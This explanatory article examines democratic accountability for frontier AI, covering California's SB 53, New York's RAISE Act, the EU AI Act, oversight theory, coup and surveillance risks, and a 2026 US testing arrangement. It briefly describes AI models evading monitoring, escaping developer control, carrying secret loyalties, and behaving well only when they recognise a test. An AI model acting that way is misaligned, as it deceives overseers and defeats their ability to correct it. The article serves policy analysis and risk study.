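# Democratic accountability for frontier AI: public risk reports, outside review, whistleblower protection and legislative hearings

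## What accountability means and who owes it for frontier AI

Democratic accountability for frontier AI is the set of arrangements through which citizens and their representatives find out what the developers of the most capable AI systems are doing, question them about it and hold them responsible. The officials who supervise those developers are accountable too. Six arrangements recur in law and policy debate. A *risk report* is a developer's account of the dangers of its models and its safeguards against them. An *incident report* is a notice to an authority or the public that an AI system has caused serious harm or nearly did. In an *outside review*, people not employed by the developer examine its safety claims. A *protected disclosure* is a report of danger or wrongdoing that an insider cannot legally be punished for making. At an *oversight hearing*, a legislative committee questions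 witnesses. *Sanctions*, such as fines, enforce the other five.

### Who builds frontier AI, and what outsiders can see

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training until the model produces useful answers. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One such model may draft a contract, write software and explain a chemistry paper. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use the amount of computing that went into training as a stand-in. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Later rounds of training count towards the total, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an online archive of AI laws. A chip that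 performs 10^15 operations a second would take over 3,000 years to reach that total, and 30,000 such chips running continuously would take between five and six weeks.

Very few companies can pay for that. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of the developers SB 53 covers.

Computing power is a rough measure of danger. California's legislators wrote in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too. They required the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the act's definitions. The department must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model falls under the act, which is difficult because the developer keeps the records of its own training runs.

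A developer knows much more about its model's safety than outsiders do. It knows what data went into training, what its tests found, which problems its staff patched and how employees use the model before any customer sees it. Members of the public see only the answers to their own questions. Outside researchers can probe a released model but can't see the unreleased one behind it. In SB 53, California's legislators noted that the major developers already voluntarily published safety frameworks (statements of which severe risks they track and what they will do about them), but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The act deliberately closes only part of this gap. Large developers must send a state office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but those summaries are exempt from California's public-records law.

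### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

In ordinary speech, "accountable" is a term of praise that can mean open, fair, responsive or well run. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of the European Union's institutions, Mark Bovens (2007) defined accountability more narrowly, as a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

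Suppose a developer has finished training a model and must decide whether to release it. Its tests show that the model gives some help to a person trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Managers conclude that filters on the model's answers reduce the risk enough, and they release it. The company is the actor, and the conduct is its decision to rely on those filters and release the model. In its account, the company would give the test results and its reasons for trusting the filters. A forum, such as a regulator or a legislative committee, could then ask who tried to break the filters and for how long, and whether anyone inside the company objected. It could conclude that the decision was reckless. The company might then face a fine, an order, or an unpleasant appearance in front of television cameras, which Bovens also counts as a consequence.

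He held that the *possibility* of consequences is essential to accountability, though a forum need not impose any. Without that possibility, the company is only supplying information. He was less strict about the source of the obligation, which may be formal, informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. That leniency deserves some suspicion for frontier AI, because a developer that publishes its test results by choice can stop when they become embarrassing, which is when a forum would want them.

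Transparency, consultation and control are sometimes taken for accountability, but they fall short of this definition. If the developer posts its results on a website and nobody in particular has the job of reading them, that is transparency, which Bovens treats only as a precondition of accountability. Inviting the public to comment before the release is consultation, because an account comes after the decision. A government order forbidding the release may be justified, but it is control, because it does not depend on anyone explaining anything.

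Bovens also described two practical problems that apply to a release decision. The first is the problem of many eyes. Public bodies face at least five kinds of forum (political, legal, administrative, professional and social), each with its own standards. A court asks whether the developer broke a rule, while a legislative committee may care more about whether voters would have accepted the risk, and fellow engineers about whether the testing was competent. Social forums, such as campaign groups and the general public, often have no means of judging or sanctioning. The second is the problem of many hands. Dozens of people contribute to the decision, from the engineers who built the filters to the executives who signed the release, and an outsider can hardly tell who did what. One remedy is to hold the organisation answerable as a whole. SB 53 does this by penalising the developer rather than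 named managers. The forum then has much less to investigate, but no individual has to explain his or her part.

### Three forms of legitimacy

A release decision may satisfy a regulator and still leave people asking why a company was entitled to make it. That is a question about legitimacy, the standing that gives those subject to a decision reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. Vivien Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, traces the usual vocabulary to the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who from 1970 onwards divided democratic legitimacy into two forms:

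- *Input legitimacy* depends on who had a say. Citizens take part, chiefly through elections, and the decision responds to what they want.
- *Output legitimacy* depends on results. The decision solves the problem it was meant to solve, for the people it affects.

Schmidt added a third, *throughput legitimacy*, which concerns whether the process of governing between input and output is competent, accountable, transparent and open to the people with a stake in it. She matched input and output to government "by the people" and "for the people" in Abraham Lincoln's formula for democracy, and added government *with* the people to describe throughput.

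In the example of the pathogen and the filters, a company makes an output argument when it defends releasing the model by pointing to diseases it may help cure. A critic who replies that nobody elected the company is making an input argument, and the two may never address each other's point. The throughput question is whether the company tested honestly, recorded dissent and let someone else check its work.

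Schmidt's most useful claim is that input and output can partly stand in for each other, but throughput works differently. People may put up with a remote authority that performs well, or with mediocre policy that they chose themselves. A fair and open procedure will rarely persuade the public to forgive a bad result or the lack of any say, but an oppressive, incompetent, corrupt or biased one discredits the whole enterprise, including its good results. In an earlier working paper with nearly the same title, Schmidt (2010) was more hopeful and stressed that the three could strengthen one another in a "virtuous circle".

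She was writing about the EU, and reasoned from scholarship and cases there without measuring opinion, so applying her argument to AI companies is an analogy, though it seems a sound one. It limits what we can expect from risk reports, outside reviews and protected disclosures, which are nearly all throughput devices. They can expose a bad process, but they do not give citizens a vote on how much risk to run. That has to come through elected legislatures, which is one reason hearings and statutes matter even where technical experts know more than the legislators.

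### Inspection and complaint

Long before AI, legislatures had to oversee agency officials who knew more than legislators did. The sociologist Max Weber argued that officials protect their power by keeping what they know secret, and some later scholars concluded that a legislature that delegates a technical matter in effect gives up control of it.

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz disputed this in a 1984 article on the United States Congress, which Asya Magazinnik (2020) summarises for MIT students in *Introduction to the American Political Process*. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, sending people into the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they enable citizens and interest groups to watch for problems by giving them access to information, standing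 to sue and help in organising. Members who want re-election prefer fire alarms, because patrols are expensive and mostly find nothing, while alarms shift the cost to others and direct legislators to the problems their voters care about. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that a Congress that seems to neglect oversight may be doing plenty of it.

Oversight that relies on people raising alarms depends on whether those people are reliable. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) examined this problem in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*. They observed that a legislator can learn about an agency by monitoring it directly, relying on its own report, or listening to a knowledgeable third party. Direct monitoring takes time and loses much of the benefit of delegating. The agency has the information but may not want to share it, and the third party may have its own agenda. Because anyone who communicates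 has an opportunity to lie, the legislator needs to know whether the informant has a motive to do so.

Lupia and McCubbins made the point with a model in which policies are positions on a line from 0 to 1 and each player wants the outcome nearest its own ideal point. For AI, the line could measure how freely developers may release models, with 0 the strictest rule and 1 the loosest. The legislature's ideal is 0.4 and the present rule is at 0.5. An agency proposes a change, but legislators cannot tell whether it would move the rule to 0.45, which they should accept, or to 0.9, which they should reject. An informant whose ideal is 0.35 ranks these options as they do and has no reason to mislead them. An informant at 0.8 prefers the present rule to 0.45 but prefers 0.9 to the present rule, and so gains by deceiving them in either case. In practice, the legislature may not know its informant's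 ideal point. Lupia and McCubbins therefore looked to institutional design, including ways to make lying less worthwhile, and judged that Congress has enough such tools to manage the authority it delegates.

The arrangements for frontier AI fall at different points on this scale. Protected disclosure, in which an insider sees a danger and reports it, is the purest alarm. Incident reports are also alarms, though usually the developer must file them. SB 53 also requires California to give members of the public a way to file one. A risk report is the regulated party's own account, and its weakness is that its author knows the most and has the most to lose. SB 53 makes false statements about catastrophic risk unlawful, which is meant to deter lying. Outside review comes closest to a patrol, provided the reviewers come routinely and see what they need to see. SB 53 only requires a large developer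 to describe its approach to using outside assessors, so the company largely decides what they examine. A hearing that a committee calls after a leak is a response to an alarm, although Magazinnik's summary lists hearings among the patrols.

The public should probably rely less on alarms here than McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress could, because their argument needs outsiders who notice when something has gone wrong. A pensioner knows at once when a cheque does not arrive, but nobody outside a developer notices that an unreleased model has learned to evade its monitoring. If the first visible sign is a catastrophe, the alarm has come too late. This leaves employees as nearly the only people who can raise an alarm early, and strengthens the case for routine inspection despite the cost.

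Magazinnik notes another objection to the theory. The political scientist Rachel Potter argues that agencies do not passively submit to the procedures legislators design, and that they gain from moving first. Developers have the same advantage, because under SB 53 each large developer writes the safety framework that the state will later judge it by.

### Companies and governments as account-givers

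Bovens's scheme fits governments more easily than companies. In a parliamentary democracy, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to civil servants, and each group answers to the one that gave it power. Representatives and ministers are therefore actors when they give an account and forums when they receive one. No such chain connects the public to an AI developer, because citizens did not give the company its power and cannot take it back at an election. Its managers answer by default to owners and investors. Bovens points out that a forum need not be the actor's principal, since courts are not, but the obligation must then come from something other than delegation. For companies it comes mainly from statute, and where no statute applies it depends on custom and the company's goodwill.

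Governments owe a separate account of how they use the powers and information that such statutes give them. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties in SB 53. If the office never sues, the public cannot tell without asking whether that is because developers behave well, because the office lacks staff, or because it prefers to avoid a fight with a large employer. Much of the evidence is also confidential. From 2027, the Attorney General and the state's Office of Emergency Services must each report yearly to the Legislature and the Governor on reports from employees and on safety incidents, but in anonymous and aggregated form. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a federal agency's own use of a frontier model would have to be examined in some other forum.

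A regime can therefore do well on the first account and badly on the second. If developers tell officials everything in confidence and officials tell the public nothing, the companies are accountable to the state, but the state doesn't have to answer to anyone for how it handles them.

### The rules in December 2026

California and the EU already impose legal duties to give an account, and New York's begin within weeks. California's SB 53 has two tiers. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold. A *large frontier developer*, which has heavier duties, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The act concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people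 or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The definition does not cover discrimination, small-scale fraud or lost jobs. The act sets no general starting date, so it took effect under California's default rule, normally on 1 January of the year after enactment. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) dates its obligations from 1 January 2026.

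The duties in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk, though the act is often described as already in force because Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. She signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the same effective date for the amendments, which bring the act close to California's. Davis Polk describes the same two tiers as in California. The computing threshold is again 10^26 operations, and the act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* puts the revenue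 threshold at $500 million.

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies more widely. It places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes such risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. These duties began on 2 August 2025 under Article 113, and the European Commission's power to fine providers followed a year later. Article 111 gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Providers can sign the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 and use it to show that they meet the act's binding duties.

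The US has no comparable federal statute. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework to give the government access to leading models before release, but participation is voluntary. Two drafts in Congress would go further, but could also override the state laws. The House draft, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would override them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and that their draft would also override state AI laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still considered a federal standard only a possibility after the November midterm elections.

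| Rule | Who is covered | From what date | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same two tiers, for models with a link to New York | 1 January 2027 | Not yet |
| EU, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 | Yes |
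| EU, Code of Practice | Providers that sign it | Published July 2025 | No, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the AI Act |
| US federal, White House framework | Developers that choose to take part | Executive order of June 2026 | No |

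## How a safety regime can become technocratic or authoritarian

Each of these rules gives somebody power over frontier AI, or leaves it with somebody who already has it. A common worry about safety regimes is that this power will escape the public's control. Set out as an argument, the worry has four premises:

1. Frontier AI could do harm so severe that somebody must act before it happens.
2. Judging the danger takes knowledge that few people have, and some of that knowledge is unsafe to publish.
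3. Those few people will therefore decide how much risk everybody runs, and outsiders will be unable to check their reasons.
4. People whose reasons nobody can check tend to put their own values in place of the public's, or to keep their powers after the danger has passed.

If all four hold, a safety regime can still go wrong in two ways. It becomes technocratic when experts decide how much risk is acceptable, and for whose benefit, and present the choice as a technical finding even though it belonged to voters. It becomes authoritarian when claims of catastrophe are used to justify secrecy, surveillance and executive discretion that outlast the emergency. Either can happen without the other, since a panel of scientists might make that choice without spying on anyone, and a government might seize emergency powers without consulting scientists.

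The third premise is the doubtful one. Few people can interpret a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but many more can check who made the decision, under what rule, and whether the decision-maker stood to gain from it. Whether outsiders can make these checks depends on how the regime is designed.

### Value choices presented as technical findings

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) found the technocratic pattern in their own field, existential risk studies. The field studies human extinction and global catastrophe, and its best-known texts give AI a high priority. Cremer and Kemp objected to its most popular definition of existential catastrophe, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. This definition covers both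 a nuclear war that killed everybody and a billion years in which people lived sustainably and equitably but made no major technological progress. An estimate of existential risk that uses it therefore depends on a judgment about humanity's purpose, which readers will miss if they see only the percentage.

Expected-value calculations, which multiply the value of an outcome by its probability, can also hide moral judgments. Bostrom calculated that if there is even a 1% chance of 10^54 people living in the future, cutting existential risk by a tiny fraction of a percentage point is worth more than saving a billion lives. The multiplication is sound, but the result depends on counting a possible future person as much as a living one, which is morally disputed.

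Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the public rejects these values is thin. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories to which Bostrom's reasoning belongs, and they concede that nobody has properly surveyed the wider population. But their argument does not depend on public opposition, only on the point that the question is one of values, which technical knowledge cannot settle. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies this idea to AI, arguing that even an adviser that reliably produces better policy does not gain the right to govern by doing so.

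Regulators have made choices of this kind too. Ministers set up the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, in November 2023 without legislation. Its mandate shifted twice in 15 months, from general AI safety towards national security, and excluded bias and discrimination, according to a second paper by Rost, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Ministers therefore settled a political question, whether a testing body should look for bias, without a vote. In the EU, Parliament voted for an AI Act that includes fairness and human oversight, but private standards bodies then had the job of turning those terms into technical specifications. The research organisation METR found that developers have no common threshold for what counts as a dangerous capability. They disagree partly because the science is immature, and probably also because some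 are willing to accept more risk than others.

California's SB 53 shows that a legislature can openly decide which harms matter most. Its definition of catastrophic risk reflects that decision, and voters who dislike the definition know which politicians to blame.

In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any cognitive task at least as well as the median person. They argue that public debate has dealt with guardrails for building AGI but skipped the question of whether to build it, which a few people at very few companies are deciding for everyone. They don't think consultation solves this, because a company that invites public input still controls the agenda and decides where input is welcome. When the public interest conflicts with the return on tens of billions of dollars, they expect the investors to win. They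 would have the public decide first whether it wants AGI at all, and would then add deep democratic oversight and a publicly funded alternative to the companies.

Lazar and Pascal also describe how a technocracy could arise without any technocrats seeking power. If AGI were safe and governed better than people do, schools, workplaces and government agencies would have good reason to let it draft and enforce their rules, and later to let it choose which problems to tackle. Each step would look sensible, but eventually only the AGI would be setting priorities. This is a prediction, supported mainly by research on automation, which Lazar and Pascal interpret as showing that people who supervise automatic systems fail to use their controls when it matters. If they are right, a regulator may keep the legal power to overrule its AI adviser but fail to use it when needed.

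### Powers that outlast the emergency

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) gives the clearest account of how fear of catastrophe could justify sweeping powers, a case he takes seriously. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and nobody can put it back.

Suppose somebody finds an easy way to destroy a city with glass, metal and batteries. Censorship would at best delay the spread of the method, because other people would rediscover it. Restricting the materials would fail because they are everywhere. Punishment would deter most people, but Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which means more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. States would therefore have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept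 anyone preparing an attack.

Bostrom gave the example of a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what each wearer is doing, and officers who receive a suspicious feed can send police or a drone. He calculated that monitoring the whole world this way would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of global output. For cases where states themselves are the danger, he added a global authority strong enough to bind them, a role that one dominant superpower could in theory fill.

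Bostrom's argument about timing is the part most relevant to AI. A government normally has to point to a danger before it takes exceptional powers. Bostrom argued that the warning might come only hours or days ahead, so a surveillance system would have to exist before anybody saw the threat, perhaps on standby. He called this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepted that building it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it. He suggested safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates. He also argued that building a system carefully in calm conditions might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

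Cremer and Kemp call surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", which is unfair, since he wrote that he offered no judgement on the overall balance of the arguments. Their better point is about how others could use his essay. An aspiring autocrat can quote the recommendation and leave out the qualifications. The argument that officials must prepare before any danger is visible also removes the usual test for granting emergency powers, since the absence of visible danger is no longer a reason to refuse them.

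Cremer and Kemp drew their evidence from history. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still broadly supported the American surveillance network when they wrote, two decades later. Fear of sudden nuclear war left one person, the president, able to order a launch, and justified unprecedented secrecy that, in their view, did little to stop the weapons from spreading. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where executives had more emergency provisions to use, after allowing for the severity and size of the disaster. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because badly prepared governments write more emergency powers into law. The historical cases show that such powers can persist, but not how often, because Cremer and Kemp did not count the emergencies that ended on schedule. Rost describes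 one such emergency, in which Cincinnatus was appointed dictator of Rome in 458 BC under a six-month limit, settled the crisis and resigned after sixteen days. The scholars Ferejohn and Pasquino, whom Rost also cites, found that the Roman model's usual weakness is the return to normal, because the arrangements for it are weaker than those for handing over power.

Advanced AI could make it easier to misuse concentrated power. A coup ordinarily needs soldiers and officials to obey, and any of them may refuse. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI more capable than humans would create a new coup threat. A summary with the same title from Forethought, their research organisation, identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and treats established democracies as vulnerable too. It gives three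 reasons for concern. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, someone could build secret loyalties into AI that are hard to detect, or a few people could gain exclusive access to capabilities such as weapons design and cyberattack.

One obvious way to keep a dangerous model from terrorists is to confine it to a few vetted people, but this creates the exclusive access that would help someone plotting a coup. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, auditing them for secret loyalties, and having governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. They also want governments to oversee AI projects more closely, which reduces the danger from company executives but adds to the danger from officials unless someone oversees them too. Their work is a forecast about systems that surpass top human experts in the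 relevant fields, and no actual AI-enabled coup supports it. But the remedies would be a small burden compared with the harm, and several would be good practice even without the threat of a coup.

### Replies to the argument

A central bank can raise interest rates without a popular vote, and few people think this ends democracy. Rost explains that legislatures delegate the decision to independent experts because elected politicians are constantly tempted to stimulate the economy now and leave the inflation for later. The bank publishes minutes, its leaders testify before the legislature, and politicians choose its next leaders. Paul Tucker, a writer on central banking whom Rost cites, considers such delegation legitimate only with a clear and limited mandate, transparency, and explicit constraints on its scope. Politicians may be similarly tempted with AI to seek investment and a national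 lead now and leave the risk to their successors.

This reply refutes any claim that expert decisions are inherently undemocratic. It also answers the third premise, because the experts are few and outsiders still check them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a closer comparison for AI regulation, since it can keep a product off the market. It has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, publishes summaries of its decisions, holds its advisory committee meetings in public and can order recalls. Rost rated its accountability strong.

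Outsiders can judge a central bank by comparing inflation with its target, but they could not judge an AI safety agency by its results. The agency would succeed when no catastrophe happened, and a year without one could mean that its officials did excellent work, that they did nothing, or that the models were harmless. Outsiders would have to judge the agency by its reasons and procedures instead, so it ought to publish more about how it makes decisions than a central bank does.

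There is a serious case for secrecy. Bostrom calls the risk that comes from spreading true information an "information hazard", and a detailed report on how a model helped testers towards a pathogen would be a clear example. He notes that when many people can each publish something independently, somebody almost certainly will, even if most of them think it unwise. Letting each expert decide what is safe to release is therefore a poor rule. But Bostrom also reports the opposing argument that a government becomes dangerously unaccountable when it justifies drastic action by citing secret information. The American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s because of a similar belief.

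Each argument is right about different documents. Test results and methods that would help an attacker should stay secret, and so should exact test questions, because a developer could train its model to pass them. These reasons for secrecy don't apply to which officials make the decisions, the legal basis for those decisions, the general standard they apply, or how many models they have delayed.

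Elected bodies are also slow. Bostrom observed that negotiation and domestic opposition can delay international agreements for decades, while a new danger might leave very little time to respond. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, answer that democratic procedures need not be slow if governments and companies invest in better ones. So far there is little evidence for this, since the AI companies' experiments they describe were mostly non-binding consultations with no release deadline. A better answer is that a legislature need not rule on each model. The FDA lets the maker of an AI device get a range of planned changes approved in advance, so that only changes outside that range trigger a new review. Rost suggests doing the same for frontier AI by fixing capability thresholds, test methods and the conditions for outside review beforehand. Legislators could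 then spend a year on a rule that officials could apply in a week. Rost warns that the method would fail against a model that can recognise a test and behave well during it.

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley argues that people often call AI undemocratic when they mean that they dislike it and believe all decent people agree. He distinguishes pluralist democracy, in which people with different ideas of a good life share control over how they are governed without crushing one another, from "homogenizing" democracy, in which the majority's values bind everyone. Under the second kind, a town that votes on every building might never let its Muslim minority build a mosque. He likewise sees no democratic duty to ban a product that a quarter of the public likes and half hates.

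He also doubts that critics of the companies would like real public input. His example is a Google ethics board of nine outsiders, which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, helped create. The board had no power to block anything. It collapsed within about a week of its announcement, after protesters objected to the appointment of a conservative member and other members resigned.

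Masley points out that many private decisions change society without a vote, so Lazar and Pascal need an argument for their claim that private pursuit of AGI is "self-evidently undemocratic". His point is a much weaker objection to the worry that a safety regime can become technocratic or authoritarian. He is criticising opponents of data centres and people who want chatbots to reflect majority opinion, and he agrees that concentrated power and risks imposed on people who never accepted them are proper subjects of democratic control. He does show that anyone who calls an arrangement undemocratic should say which decision they mean, whom it binds, and what check is missing.

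The alternative to a safety regime needs the same scrutiny. If officials do not decide whether a model is safe enough to release, its developer does, and the public has no more say. A regime can be too secretive and still be better than leaving the decision to developers.

### Two proposed tests

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, of how much of a decision an authority has handed to a democratic process. They call a process democratic if its participants are equal in some way at an essential stage. Their definition includes elections, but they mainly have in mind assemblies of citizens chosen by lot. The authority may be a company, a regulator or any other body that can decide alone.

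- At L0 the authority decides by itself.
- At L1 a democratic process advises it.
- At L2 the process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance.
- At L3 the decision is binding.
- At L4 a set event, such as the planned release of a model, automatically starts a binding process.
- At L5 democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes.

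In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed principles for a model. The project reached L1, because the company chose what to do with the principles. A higher level is not always better, since a binding vote by ill-informed or unrepresentative people could be worse than no vote. Thirteen further dimensions therefore cover the quality of the process, the authority's ability to bind itself, and public trust. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing a decision is strongest when the decision burdens other people who cannot opt out and its effects are large enough to justify the expense. They list the safety thresholds for releasing a model among the likely decisions to share.

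Rost's test suits an existing arrangement better, because it also covers courts, statutes and the power to intervene. It has six dimensions, each with a question and written indicators for four ratings: strong, adequate, strained and failing. Rost applied it to six arrangements, and the developers' voluntary commitments did worst, failing on four dimensions. The ratings are one person's judgements, and Rost presents the patterns in them only as hypotheses for other raters to test. The indicators are still useful because a critic who applies them has to name the defect.

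### The American testing arrangement of 2026

The voluntary framework in the June 2026 executive order would let the US government see the leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on sending technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) judged that this amounts to licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

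The decision to release a model is at L0 on the Democracy Levels because no public process is known to advise on it. An elected government and a company's board both get that level, so the scale is of little use here. Rost's dimensions distinguish between the two. The table uses Rost's own ratings for the UK institute and the voluntary commitments. The ratings for the American arrangement apply the same indicators to what is publicly known about it.

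| Dimension | Question | UK AI Security Institute | Developers' voluntary commitments | US testing arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do those in charge justify decisions publicly, in terms that people bound by them could accept? | Strained | Failing | Strained |
| Accountability | Can an independent forum get information, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Adequate | Failing | Failing |
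| Corrigibility | Can an outside body correct or halt the AI system? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Non-domination | Can affected people effectively contest decisions? | Strained | Failing | Strained |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the level where it works, with room for self-government? | Adequate | Strained | Adequate |
| Resilience | Would the arrangement survive the failure of one part? | Strained | Failing | Strained |

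The arrangement has more democratic authority than a company's promises, because an elected president's administration runs it and export controls rest on statute. But Congress has passed no law on who may release a frontier model, and the public cannot read whatever standard officials apply. Rost's indicators of "strained" legitimacy include a contested democratic basis and inaccessible justifications, and the arrangement has both. Calling the framework voluntary weakens its legitimacy further, because officials can use a power of approval without having to justify holding it.

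*Accountability.* Developers answer to officials, who can examine a model before release and have shown that they can impose consequences. The officials' own accountability to the public fails on Rost's indicators. These require all three of Bovens's elements (information, debate and consequences), and the refusal to release information removes the first. A more lenient rater might say "strained", because journalists have found out a good deal and Congress can still summon witnesses. Publishing the general standard, the names of the responsible officials and the number of models delayed would settle the disagreement in the government's favour without helping an attacker.

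The arrangement does well on *corrigibility* because the Commerce Department got two models withdrawn. The UK institute fails on this dimension because it cannot block a release. The arrangement rates only "adequate" because export controls are meant for transfers abroad and are poorly suited to a model that is dangerous at home. Rost's question is also only about correcting the AI system. A government that withdrew models on a whim would score just as well, so a high rating means little without the next dimension.

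*Non-domination* is a standard from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who considers people unfree if somebody can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does. A developer could presumably challenge an export-control order in court, but that is hard without knowing the criteria behind the decision. If the government only makes a request, there is no order to challenge, and a company will hesitate to refuse a government that can force a withdrawal. Customers who lost access for nineteen days, and members of the public who might have wanted the models kept back for longer, have even weaker ways to contest these decisions. The 30 days of early access also raise the concern about exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues describe. Officials may only test the models, but nobody outside can confirm this while the terms remain secret.

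Under the principle of subsidiarity, national government is a sensible level for testing models that people use across the country, and state laws such as California's still apply. The arrangement is weaker abroad, because export controls affect people in other countries, who cannot vote in American elections.

The framework rests on an executive order, so a later order could revoke it, as Executive Order 14179 did to the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements in January 2025. This fragility offers limited reassurance to anyone who fears an authoritarian turn, because a president could also expand the framework by executive order.

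## Writing and judging a public risk report

Both Bovens's definition of accountability and Rost's test begin with information. Frontier AI developers publish most of what they tell the public about danger in their risk reports, and California relies heavily on these reports. A California Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that uses transparency to make developers safe and accountable. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

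### Which documents the law requires

SB 53 requires three documents from a large developer. The first is its safety framework, which it must publish, follow and review at least once a year. AGORA's copy of the act lists ten subjects for the framework, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The act sets no thresholds itself. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

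The second is a transparency report, due by the time the developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow their frameworks. Developers may put all this in a system card, the technical document they usually publish with a model.

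Under the act, "deploy" means making a model available to somebody else, so a model that only the company's own staff use needs no transparency report. The third document, the confidential summary of internal-use risks, covers such models. The developer sends it to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system it called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, one of its most advanced models. The company had no plans to release Model 2, and the act did not require a public report on it.

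Illinois, like New York, has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In the EU, a company that signs the Code of Practice sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must normally do so by the time the model reaches the market, and may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The public gets at most a summary, which the company must publish only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Officials in the EU may therefore learn much more about a model than those in California, but the public could learn less.

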